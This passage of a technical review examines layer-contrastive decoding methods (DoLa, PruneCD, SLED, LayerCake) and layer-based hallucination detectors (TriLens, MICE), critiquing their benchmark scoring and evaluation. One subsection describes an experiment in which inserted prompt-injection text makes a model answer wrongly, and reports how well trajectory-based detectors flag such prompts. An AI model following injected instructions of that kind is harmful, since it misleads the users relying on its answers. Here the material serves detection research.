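High apathy is supposed to mean that attention and the MLPs hardly alter the residual stream. Apathy began to increase at about the same layer as the answers' probabilities, and the researchers conclude that models differ in when the stream settles. But doubling the length of both vectors used to compute apathy also doubles the apathy, so it can increase just because the stream's vectors get longer. Without normalisation, longer vectors also produce larger logits, so growth in length could contribute to both increases.

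Da Silva and colleagues may also have missed settings that work, because they tried other values of $\alpha$ only with the range of layers that had done best at $\alpha = 0.1$. For LLaMA-7B, this was the second half of the network. For the other small models except Qwen, it was the whole network, where a flat early layer is most likely to be selected. They don't report results for Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral using only the second half with the filter off, so some of the difference between LLaMA-7B and its successors could come from the candidate layers rather than the models.

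### Written answers and current software

Da Silva and colleagues left out TruthfulQA's written answers because the original evaluation depends on a fine-tuned GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer offers. They therefore did not test the largest improvements that remain after accounting for the scoring problem.

Researchers disagree about how useful DoLa was in later studies. A conference poster on the method, *DoLa Poster*, lists studies in which it was useful, including some on models that process images and a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues on fine-tuning models for factuality. Da Silva and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of little or no improvement. The disagreement may be about how large a gain must be to count as an improvement.

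DoLa used to be part of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models. An older Hugging Face guide, *Generation strategies*, recommends high layers for short answers and low layers for long reasoning, and advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2. In the guide's demonstration of DoLa, a 1.7-billion-parameter model asked for the world's highest peak correctly named Mount Everest, but gave its height as almost 9.5 kilometres and, in the same sentence, about 19,000 feet. The real height is 8.8 kilometres, or about 29,000 feet. The guide doesn't show what the model would have written without DoLa, so DoLa may not have caused the errors.

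The library's more recent documentation, Hugging Face's *Generation*, lists five generation methods and no longer includes DoLa. Users can still load DoLa from a separate repository that Hugging Face staff uploaded. The new list also omits contrastive search and diverse beam search, which the older guide covered, so Hugging Face seems to have removed DoLa to simplify the library, not because of a problem with the method.

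The separate code for replicating the original results differs from the published method in two ways. It averages the divergences over all the prompts in a batch and picks one premature layer for the whole batch, so the answer to one question can depend on the other questions in the batch. It also reverses the direction of the KL divergences. For a distribution $p$ and the midpoint $m$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence uses $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/m_i)$, whereas the code computes $\sum_i m_i \log (m_i/p_i)$. This quantity has no upper limit, and using it can change the selected layer.

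## Later methods that change what is contrasted

On newer models, DoLa's contrast often leaves the answer unchanged. Several later methods still use a contrast but replace the single premature layer.

### A pruned copy in place of an early layer

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how flat DoLa's premature predictions are. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and compared the full model's predictions with those from DoLa's premature layer and those from a copy of the model that lacked several middle layers.

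| Prediction | Average entropy (nats) | Tokens shared with the full model's top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |
| DoLa's premature layer | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Pruned copy | 2.27 | 15.50 |

An even split over this model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The premature prediction was close to an even split, so it gave DoLa almost nothing to contrast with. In a worked example, the premature layer's largest logits were all below 0.3. Part of this flatness may come from the missing normalisation in Hugging Face's DoLa code, which Yu and colleagues used for text generation.

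PruneCD instead removes layers from the middle and lets the vector pass through the remaining ones, including those that sharpen the prediction near the output. To choose the layers, it deletes one at a time and records the fall in MC1 on TruthfulQA, then removes the few whose loss did the most damage. The score of a token is

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pruned}}(x)$$

with the same plausibility filter as DoLa. The full and pruned models run side by side in one batch, which slows generation only from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second.

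On TruthfulQA's written answers, the 8B model's share of truthful and informative replies rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because truthfulness rose by only 4 points while informativeness doubled. With PruneCD, the model often added a reason after "I have no comment", and the automatic judge then counted the reply as informative.

Gains on the factual question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions were about half a point. The gain on GSM8K was larger, from 77.2% to 81.4%, although GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning more than factual recall. In the weakest results, truthfulness fell from 73.4% to 66.5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and MC2 fell from 65.1% to 60.4% in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

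Yu and colleagues tuned the number of removed layers and $\lambda$ separately for each benchmark. When they fixed $\lambda$ and chose the layers on TruthfulQA alone, the 8B model kept its gain on GSM8K, but its gain on StrategyQA shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2. TruthfulQA has no separate training set, so the search for layers probably used questions that also count towards the reported MC1 score.

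### Following each token over many layers

DoLa uses one premature layer for every candidate token, even though candidates can gain probability at different depths. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, measure each token's growth separately. They take its probability at every layer in a chosen range, divide by the total to get shares $q_l(v)$, and calculate the entropy of those shares. A low entropy then raises the token's final probability $P_N$:

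$$H(v) = -\sum_l q_l(v) \ln q_l(v), \qquad P'(v) \propto e^{-\lambda H(v)}\, P_N(v)$$

(The published formula for $H$ lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

In the Washington example, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.50 at each of four layers, while "Olympia" has 0.01, 0.01, 0.08 and finally 0.40. The entropy across layers is 1.39 nats for "Seattle" and 0.63 nats for "Olympia". When $\lambda$ is 1, "Olympia" overtakes "Seattle" by 0.63 to 0.37.

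The entropy doesn't depend on the order of the layers. A token that peaked in the middle layers and then declined gets the same bonus as one that rose late, if its final probability is high enough to pass the filter. The method therefore favors tokens whose probability is uneven across layers, which is a looser criterion than late growth.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, the share of truthful written answers on TruthfulQA rose from 58.4% to 66.7%, and MC1 rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. The MC2 scores for ordinary decoding match those that other researchers obtained with proper probabilities, so the length bonus in DoLa's original scoring does not seem to inflate these results. The multiple-choice gains are very small, and in the 13B version MC1 rose by 0.1 points and MC2 did not rise. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which belongs to a model family on which DoLa had done badly, truthfulness fell from 73.6% to 70.8%.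 Wu, Shen and colleagues chose their settings with validation runs on each benchmark.

Yu and colleagues reimplemented the method as a baseline for PruneCD, which provides a partly independent test. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the MC1 score by 1.4 points, lowered truthfulness by 2.2 points, and hardly changed the TriviaQA score. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the GSM8K score by 4.2 points.

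Other methods also use trends across layers. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates the probabilities of important tokens past the last layer. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear regression to the logits and reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. *TRACE* (2026) is a related method, described in its full title as trajectory correction from cross-layer evidence. Like DoLa, methods that extend a trend could make overthinking worse.

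### SLED and the effect of its cut-off

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, contrast the final layer with all earlier ones and use the result to adjust the final logits instead of replacing them. SLED keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits. For each earlier layer $n$, it asks which token would best explain the change in logits from $z_n$ to $z_N$ if training had been pushing the prediction towards that token:

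$$m_i^{(n)} = \Bigl[\max\bigl(\cos(z_n - z_N,\; p_n - e_i),\, 0\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

Here $p_n$ is the layer's prediction and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 for token $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Adding these values over the layers and normalising them gives an estimate $m_i$ of what the model "knows". The final logits then move towards the estimate:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_{N,i} - \alpha\,(p_{N,i} - m_i)$$

This is the formula at a temperature of 1. Suppose "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Tacoma" have logits of 2, 0 and 0 at an early layer and 2, 1.8 and 0 at the last. Only "Olympia" has risen, so the estimate assigns it all the probability. With $\alpha$ at 1, the probability of "Olympia" rises from 0.42 to 0.67 and that of "Seattle" falls from 0.51 to 0.27. At this $\alpha$, the adjustment can't reverse a lead of more than 2 logits.

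Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, explain SLED differently, as a weighted average of the layers' predictions. In their example, a model has to calculate the price of six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After writing "6 x 10", it wrongly predicts "=", while many intermediate layers predict another "x", which would lead to the discount. But the published rule favours the token that gained between the earlier layer and the last. If "x" and "=" were the only candidates and "=" gained on "x" in the late layers, the rule would support "=", so SLED does not simply recover answers that later layers override.

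The main tests of SLED covered Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral, including several models on which DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding. Zhang, Juan and colleagues scored TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without the softmax, as in the original DoLa tests, but they scored the ordinary baseline the same way. This makes the comparison fair and shows how much the scoring rule contributes. For Llama-2-7B, removing the softmax raises the MC2 of ordinary decoding by 16 points, from 43.4 to 59.4. SLED's contrast adds another 3.2 points, for a score of 62.6. For Llama 3 8B, SLED raised MC1 by 1.4 points but slightly lowered MC3, a third TruthfulQA measure.

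The gains on FACTOR were larger, with Llama-2-7B rising from 58.2% to 67.3% on the Wikipedia passages. A parameter test in the same paper suggests that the layers contributed little to this improvement. On a small part of FACTOR, shown in the table, Llama-2-7B scored 52% with ordinary decoding and 58% with DoLa.

| Tokens kept ($k$) | $\alpha$ = 0.01 | $\alpha$ = 1 | $\alpha$ = 2 | $\alpha$ = 10 |
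|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 51.5 |
| 50 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 41.5 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, no logit among the tokens kept can move by more than 0.01, so the contrast has almost no effect. Accuracy is still up to 14.5 points higher than with ordinary decoding. The cut-off is the most likely cause. SLED gives every token outside the top $k$ a logit of about −1,000, so an answer's total score depends mainly on how many such tokens it contains, and a false continuation probably contains more of them. This could be a useful way to score given answers, but it needs only the final layer. The chat version of Llama-2-7B shows the same pattern. With $k$ at 20, it scores 72.5% at both $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 2, compared with 64% for ordinary decoding.

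The cut-off can't change text that a model generates by always choosing its top token. On GSM8K, where the models generated their answers this way, SLED raised the accuracy of six Llama 2 models by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over ordinary decoding. The comparison with DoLa on this test is also misleading, because Llama-2-13B scored 18.9% with DoLa when every earlier layer was a candidate but 28.8% with a narrower range, close to SLED's 29.3%.

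SLED did much better on TruthfulQA's written answers, where Llama-2-7B's truthfulness rose from 32.8% to 55.8%. This is its best evidence for a real effect, although Llama-2-13B's truthfulness rose by only 7 points. Zhang, Juan and colleagues chose SLED's settings on about 5% of the data. A later revision of *SLED* covers Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss in its abstract and no longer includes the claim of an improvement of "up to 20%". In a separate comparison, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) searched for new SLED settings for each model on GSM8K.

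### Choosing the layer from attention

Another possible fault in DoLa is that it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to choose the premature layer. Yu and colleagues found that, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method always chose the lowest layer in its range (layer 0 or layer 16, depending on the range), so the choice was not really dynamic.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, keep DoLa's formula but use attention to choose the layer to contrast. They average each layer's attention across heads at the current position and try three rules for choosing a layer: the one whose attention differs most from the last layer's, the one with the most widely spread attention, and the one with the most concentrated attention.

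The table gives TruthfulQA scores as MC1 / MC2.

| Model | DoLa | Most different | Most spread | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.6 / 56.5 | 34.1 / 56.2 | 34.0 / 55.4 | 33.4 / 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 30.5 / 59.0 | 32.2 / 61.5 | 32.1 / 60.4 | 30.2 / 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.0 / 57.7 | 30.8 / 57.5 | 29.0 / 57.8 | 30.4 / 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 56.4 | 35.0 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 56.3 |

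Sakai and colleagues report that their rules consistently beat ordinary decoding, but LLaMA-33B's MC1 fell from 30.4% to 29.0% under the rule based on the most spread-out attention. On Mistral-7B, where DoLa had failed in properly scored tests, the new rules scored almost the same as DoLa. In LLaMA-7B, the rule based on differences in attention tends to choose the shallowest available layer, which may explain why its results are so close to DoLa's.

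LLaMA-7B had the largest gain, 6.3 points on MC2, but its MC1 score was lower. Sakai and colleagues follow DoLa's evaluation protocol, so the length bonus probably affects these scores. They selected the range of layers by MC3 with two-fold validation. On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, LLaMA-7B scored 62.6% with the best attention rule and 62.1% with DoLa. These results give little reason to think that attention identifies where the model adds facts.

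### Contrasting with impaired attention

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the premature layer and compares the model with versions of itself that can't attend to certain tokens. It divides tokens into punctuation (including the start-of-text marker), conceptual words such as "popular" and "sport", and functional words such as "the". In Llama-2-7B, punctuation gets most of the attention in layers 0 to 4, and attention then shifts towards conceptual words in layers 5 to 16. Blocking attention to punctuation and conceptual words in those layers changed the model's answer to a question about Japan's most popular sport from "Baseball" to "Sumo".

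LayerCake blocks punctuation in the early range and conceptual words in the middle range, in separate runs. For each type $T$, the contrast is

$$(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{original}}(x) - \log p_{\text{blocked},T}(x)$$

and the average of the two gives the final score. Thresholds limit the blocking to cases where the tokens receive a lot of attention.

An ablation on Llama-2-7B gives some support to the choice of layers. Ordinary decoding has an MC1 of 34.2%.

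| Layers with blocked attention | Conceptual words blocked | Punctuation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| 5–16 | 37.7% | 32.3% |
| 17–27 | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| 28–31 | 29.2% | 25.8% |

Only two of the eight impaired versions raise accuracy, so the choice of impairment matters. But Wu, Zhu and colleagues derived the ranges from attention on all of TruthfulQA, the same benchmark they used to test them. They also use SLED's evaluation protocol, and their ordinary MC2 of 60.4 is close to the score SLED's tests gave without the softmax. On Llama 3 8B, LayerCake raised accuracy on FACTOR's expert questions from 67.0% to 75.0%, or about 19 more correct answers out of 236. Its smallest gain in the main tests was 1.5 points, for Llama-2-7B on StrategyQA.

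### Whether layer differences carry facts

Questions with short written answers are a better basis for comparison than TruthfulQA, because neither the length bonus nor SLED's cut-off applies when models generate text. The table shows TriviaQA results as exact match / F1, where F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer. The first row combines results from two papers, which report identical scores for ordinary decoding and DoLa.

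| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | SLED | Cross-layer entropy | PruneCD | LayerCake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 44.4 / 44.3 | 45.2 / 45.3 | 47.6 / 46.3 | 46.9 / 46.8 | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1 / 40.1 | 41.1 / 40.1 | 42.3 / 41.1 | | | 51.1 / 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0 / 66.3 | 67.3 / 65.4 | | 67.1 / 66.3 | 67.5 / 66.5 | |

LayerCake's 10-point gain in exact match stands out, but the metric is suspect. Under the usual definitions, an exact match has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match score, yet it is lower in most of these cells. The papers may count any answer that contains the reference as exact, which would favour longer answers. LayerCake's gain in F1 is about half as large. On the newest model in the table, no method gains more than half a point.

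The methods also locate the useful difference in different layers. DoLa is based on the assumption that late layers add facts, but PruneCD's illustrated example removes layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32, and LayerCake impairs attention only up to layer 16. All three compare a strong prediction with a weaker one, which also worked in the original contrastive decoding with two separate models. PruneCD's gain on arithmetic fits an explanation based on this comparison at least as well as one based on facts.

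The evidence therefore supports the claim that contrasting a model with a weakened version of itself can sometimes improve its answers. It doesn't establish that the difference between layers isolates factual knowledge. A stronger test would compare PruneCD's chosen layers with random sets of layers whose removal raises perplexity by the same amount, choose all settings on unrelated data, and check whether answers improve more on factual questions than on arithmetic.

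## Detecting hallucinations from predictions across layers

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false, or that the supplied text doesn't support. The model may give such an answer a high final probability, so several research teams have looked for warning signs in the earlier layers. They hypothesize that predictions develop differently across the layers for well-supported answers than for unsupported ones. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) suggest that a prediction the model refined gradually over the second half of its layers deserves more trust than one that changed drastically in the last few, even if both end with the same distribution.

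### Turning a trajectory into features

Suppose a five-layer model gets the same question in two wordings. After "The capital of Washington State is", it correctly answers "Olympia". After "What is Washington State's capital city? It is", it answers "Seattle". The table gives invented probabilities for "Olympia", "Seattle" and "Tacoma", in that order, as if these were the only tokens.

| Layer | First wording | Entropy (bits) | Second wording | Entropy (bits) |
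|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.57 |

Both answers end with a probability of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.57 bits, so no measure of final confidence can separate them. Features of the trajectory can:

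| Feature | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 1.02 bits | 1.34 bits |
| First layer where the final token leads | 2 | 1 |
| Changes of leading token | 1 | 4 |
| Earlier layers that agree with the final token | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Three of the features make the first answer look more reliable. The depth of first appearance makes the second look more reliable, because "Seattle" happened to lead at layer 1 before losing the lead. The saturation layer, which is 2 for the first wording and 5 for the second, avoids this problem.

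Some evidence suggests that the saturation layer reflects how hard a question is. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compared this layer in Pythia 12B with the point in training after which the model's answer to the same question stopped changing. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 multiple-choice tasks, so answers that the model learned late in training tended to settle in later layers. But late saturation doesn't by itself show that an answer is wrong, because a model can answer a hard question correctly or make a mistake on an easy one.

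### Unusual prompts and false answers

The same team's experiment with instructions to answer wrongly, described earlier, tested detectors for prompt injection, in which someone inserts text into a model's input to make it disregard its instructions. The detectors were trained only on normal prompts and flagged unusual trajectories.

The table gives AUROC on five of the nine tasks for one of the two trajectory detectors and, in the last column, for the simpler detector that uses only the middle layer.

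| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

These scores measure how well the method detects unusual inputs, not false answers. Pythia answered a third of the normal BoolQ questions and almost half of the normal QNLI questions wrong. An AUROC of 1.00 means that practically every injected prompt looked more unusual than practically every normal one, including those Pythia got wrong, so the detector would treat those mistakes as normal. On SciQ, the model answered 62.6% of the injected prompts correctly, so a perfect injection detector would have flagged many correct answers.

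### The same fact asked in different ways

A better test of the hypothesis keeps the fact the same and varies only whether the model recalls it. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They wrote over 30,000 prompts that asked for facts in several wordings, and selected facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. They then tracked the first token of the correct answer across the layers on both prompts, and the first token of the wrong output on the prompt the model got wrong.

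The table shows how often each token reached the top ranks of the logit lens. Each figure is the highest rate at any layer before the output, found separately for each type of fact and then averaged over the types.

| Token | Prompt | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Answered correctly | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer | Answered wrongly | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong output | Answered wrongly | 68.0% | 92.7% |

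In most failures, then, the correct answer did not become the top prediction in the middle layers, and the model seems to have failed to retrieve it. In a minority of cases, the correct answer rose but later layers suppressed it, much as in overthinking.

With the tuned lens, correct answers had almost no probability at first and rose steeply around layer 20 of 32, whereas wrong outputs often had some probability from the first layers and rose without a clear jump. Jiang and colleagues interpret the pattern for wrong outputs as early speculation that bypasses retrieval. With the logit lens, however, wrong outputs appeared only in the last two layers.

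The wording of the failed answers could explain part of this result. Of about 200 failures that the researchers sorted by hand, only 109 named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, like the reply that a mathematician's field was "not clear from the provided biographical information". A reply like this starts with a common word, and Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to predict common words in early layers, regardless of the model's final prediction.

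Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier on each output token's probability at every layer. Using the curves from both lenses, it classified 82% to 88% of outputs correctly across four models. They split the data at random, so different wordings of one fact could appear in both the training and the test data. They did not compare the classifier with one that used only the final probability. Their average curves suggest that this baseline might have done well, because wrong outputs did not reach a notably high probability even at the last layer.

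### Entropies from every part of every layer

More recent detectors use richer features and have been tested on a larger scale. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. It keeps only the entropy of each readout, which gives 84 numbers for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network learns to classify answers from these numbers.

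They reason that attention brings in information from the text while the MLPs supply stored knowledge. If both favour the same answer, the entropies should fall together, and if they conflict, some should stay high. Yang, Gong and colleagues treat the first two readouts, which are not next-token predictions, only as useful measurements.

The test covered three models and four question-answering benchmarks, with 10,000 examples from each benchmark, half correct and half hallucinated. HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 come with labels, and a fixed procedure produced the labelled examples for HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The detector was trained on 80% of each benchmark and tested on the rest. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. Perplexity and average output entropy need no training. SAPLMA trains a classifier on the residual stream, and *ICR Probe* (2025) trains one on a measure of how each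 layer updates the stream.

| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Output entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ICR Probe | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| TriLens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

TriLens beat ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 0.121 AUROC. The only method that beat TriLens was SAPLMA, on TriviaQA with Qwen.

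The exact margin between TriLens and ICR Probe is doubtful. Yang, Gong and colleagues describe the ICR Probe scores as their own reruns on the same examples. But the four Gemma scores match those published in *ICR Probe* to four decimal places, and so do all 12 of the "rerun" scores in an appendix. New runs on newly sampled data would be very unlikely to match so exactly. If the scores are copies, the two methods were tested on different examples. Another appendix reports an average AUROC of 0.869 for TriLens, compared with 0.909 in the main results, with what appears to be the same kind of classifier. The lower figure would reduce the margin to about 8 points.

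The setting is also easier than detecting hallucinations as they happen. TriLens runs the model over an answer that is already written, so a false answer may conflict with the one the model would have generated. When a model hallucinates while generating an answer, the false answer is its top prediction, so the conflict may be much weaker.

TriLens needs only one pass through the model, but its readouts require a lot of computation. Llama-3-8B has 96 readouts for each position scored, and each is a multiplication by an unembedding matrix with about 525 million weights. That comes to about 50 billion multiplications per position, over six times what the model needs to process one token. Memory is less of a problem, because the program can discard each distribution once it has computed the entropy.

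### What the layers add to the final probability

TriLens's large lead over perplexity and output entropy doesn't show that earlier layers help, because TriLens is trained on thousands of labelled examples and those two baselines use none. The single-layer results for TriLens give a fairer comparison. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the most informative single layer in Llama and Qwen was the last one, whose entropy is the model's output entropy.

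| Model and benchmark | Last layer's entropy | Residual stream, all layers | All three readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The earlier layers add information in every case, though for Llama on TriviaQA the residual stream adds only 2 points. TriviaQA gives the model no passage to read, so of the four datasets it comes closest to testing recall from memory. *ICR Probe* also found a small gain on TriviaQA, where its trained detector beat plain perplexity by 2 to 7 points.

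Agreement with the final output is a weaker feature than entropy in most of these tests. Yang, Gong and colleagues trained the same classifier on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the final layer's, which DoLa uses to choose a layer. AUROC ranged from 0.76 on HaluEval to 0.89 on HotpotQA. The residual stream's entropies, which also supply one number per layer, gave better results on three benchmarks but slightly worse results on TriviaQA (0.85 against 0.87). Adding the divergences to TriLens barely changed its results.

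MICE is the most direct test of whether predictions across layers improve on final confidence. It estimates whether a tool call, a command that a model uses to run an outside program, is correct. After the model writes the whole call, MICE takes the top-ranked token from each layer at every position, which yields one string per layer. A separate language model measures how similar each string is to the final call. A classifier then uses these similarities and the model's own confidence, which is the product of the token probabilities, excluding formatting.

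Subramani and colleagues tested three Llama models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on a synthetic dataset covering 50 tools, with 1,500 examples for training and 750 for testing. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They measured how useful the estimates were for deciding whether to run a call. A correct call earns 1, an incorrect one costs $c$, and not calling earns 0. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the call is correct, running it pays off on average when

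$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 9, the model should run only calls that are at least 90% likely to be correct. The table shows the average score per request across the full range of thresholds. Never calling a tool would score 0.

| Classifier and features | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, confidence only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
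| Logistic regression, layers only | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Logistic regression, both | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Random forest, layers only | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, both | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

Adding features from the layers to confidence improves logistic regression very little. A random forest, which can learn more complicated combinations of features, benefits more from them. With Llama3-8B and a cost of 1, it scored 0.100 per request, against 0.035 for logistic regression on confidence alone. With confidence as its only feature, the random forest scored close to zero for all three models, so it is not a fair test of confidence alone.

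Adding information from the layers did not improve calibration. The model's raw confidence was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.184 for Llama3-8B on a smoothed version of ECE. Logistic regression on confidence alone reduced the error to 0.037, and adding the layers left it there. The layers can improve the separation of good calls from bad ones, but using them takes more compute because a second language model has to process a string for every layer.

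### Scores based on the stability of hidden states

The detectors described so far convert each layer's vector into a prediction. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare the vectors directly, measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's vector and the last layer's. For each token, they find the layer $\tau$ where the similarity curve bends most sharply and compute two scores. The first is high when the similarity varies little before $\tau$. The second is the average rise in similarity per layer after $\tau$, and they interpret a large rise as decisive convergence. They average the two scores for each token, then combine the results across tokens using the weights of one attention head.

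The method needs no labels for training. The tests covered six Qwen and Llama models and four question-answering datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough to a reference. The method had the highest AUROC in every case. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions it scored 0.837, compared with 0.733 for predictive entropy and 0.751 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning. The method also cut the running time for Qwen 7B from about 25 hours to one. The sampling baselines typically generated only five answers per question, so much of that difference comes from other overhead in their code.

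The component scores are harder to reconcile with the explanation. For Qwen 7B on CoQA, the combined AUROC was 0.767, but the two scores alone reached only 0.511 and 0.474, no better than guessing. Two uninformative scores can become informative together if their errors cancel, but then neither measures confidence in the way that Bu and colleagues describe. The second score also simplifies. The last layer's similarity to itself is 1, so the intermediate terms cancel:

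$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l - s_{l-1}) = \frac{1 - s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

In a 32-layer model with $\tau$ at layer 22, a token whose vector already has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.01, and one with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.07. An early approach to the final vector therefore counts as a sign of lower confidence, which is the reverse of the original hypothesis.

On Natural Questions, the method's advantage over predictive entropy depends on its attention weights as well as on the trajectories. When Bu and colleagues replaced the weights with a plain average over tokens, AUROC for Llama 8B fell to 0.685, below that of predictive entropy.

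*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Structural Confidence, a method that passes GPT-4o's answers through BERT and measures how smoothly BERT's last-layer vectors change from one token to the next. It sounds similar to layer-based methods, but it tracks changes across the text instead of comparing layers, and it uses a different model from the one that answered. A classifier combines 70 such measurements with a sentence embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of the text. The labels mark whether GPT-4o's answers were factually correct.

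| Features (AUROC) | FEVER | SciFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural measurements only | 0.573 | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Sentence embedding only | 0.682 | 0.255 | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.683 | 0.335 | 0.686 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.700 | 0.458 | 0.564 |

On their own, the structural measurements perform close to chance, and on FEVER and WikiBio, adding them to the embedding barely improves detection. Structural Confidence takes little computation, while SelfCheckGPT, which here uses a second model to check a single answer for contradictions, needed about six times as much computation and five times as long. These results provide no evidence about confidence across a model's layers.

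### Whether detectors transfer

A trained detector can score well by learning the peculiarities of a dataset. Yang, Gong and colleagues checked for this by training on one benchmark and testing on another. TriLens transferred best. Its average AUROC fell from 0.907 on the benchmark it was trained on to 0.848 on the others, while ICR Probe's fell from 0.825 to 0.738 and SAPLMA's from 0.778 to 0.678. However, all four benchmarks consist of English questions with short answers, and the same team prepared the examples, so the benchmarks may share some peculiarities.

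In Gemma, the most informative single layer was layer 1 on HaluEval (AUROC 0.70) and layer 2 on SQuAD2.0 (AUROC 0.75), counting from zero. Gemma has 42 layers, and at this early stage it has probably not yet compared the answer with the passage, so the entropy there may mostly reflect which words the answer contains. Training a classifier on the answer text alone would show how much of the detection needs the model's internals.

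Subramani and colleagues also tested MICE more strictly, training it on 49 of the 50 tools and testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for every tool. MICE no longer did better than baselines that only recalibrated the model's confidence. The comparison favoured those baselines, which had access to examples of every tool. Even so, some of what MICE gains from the layers may come from learning which tools the model tends to misuse.

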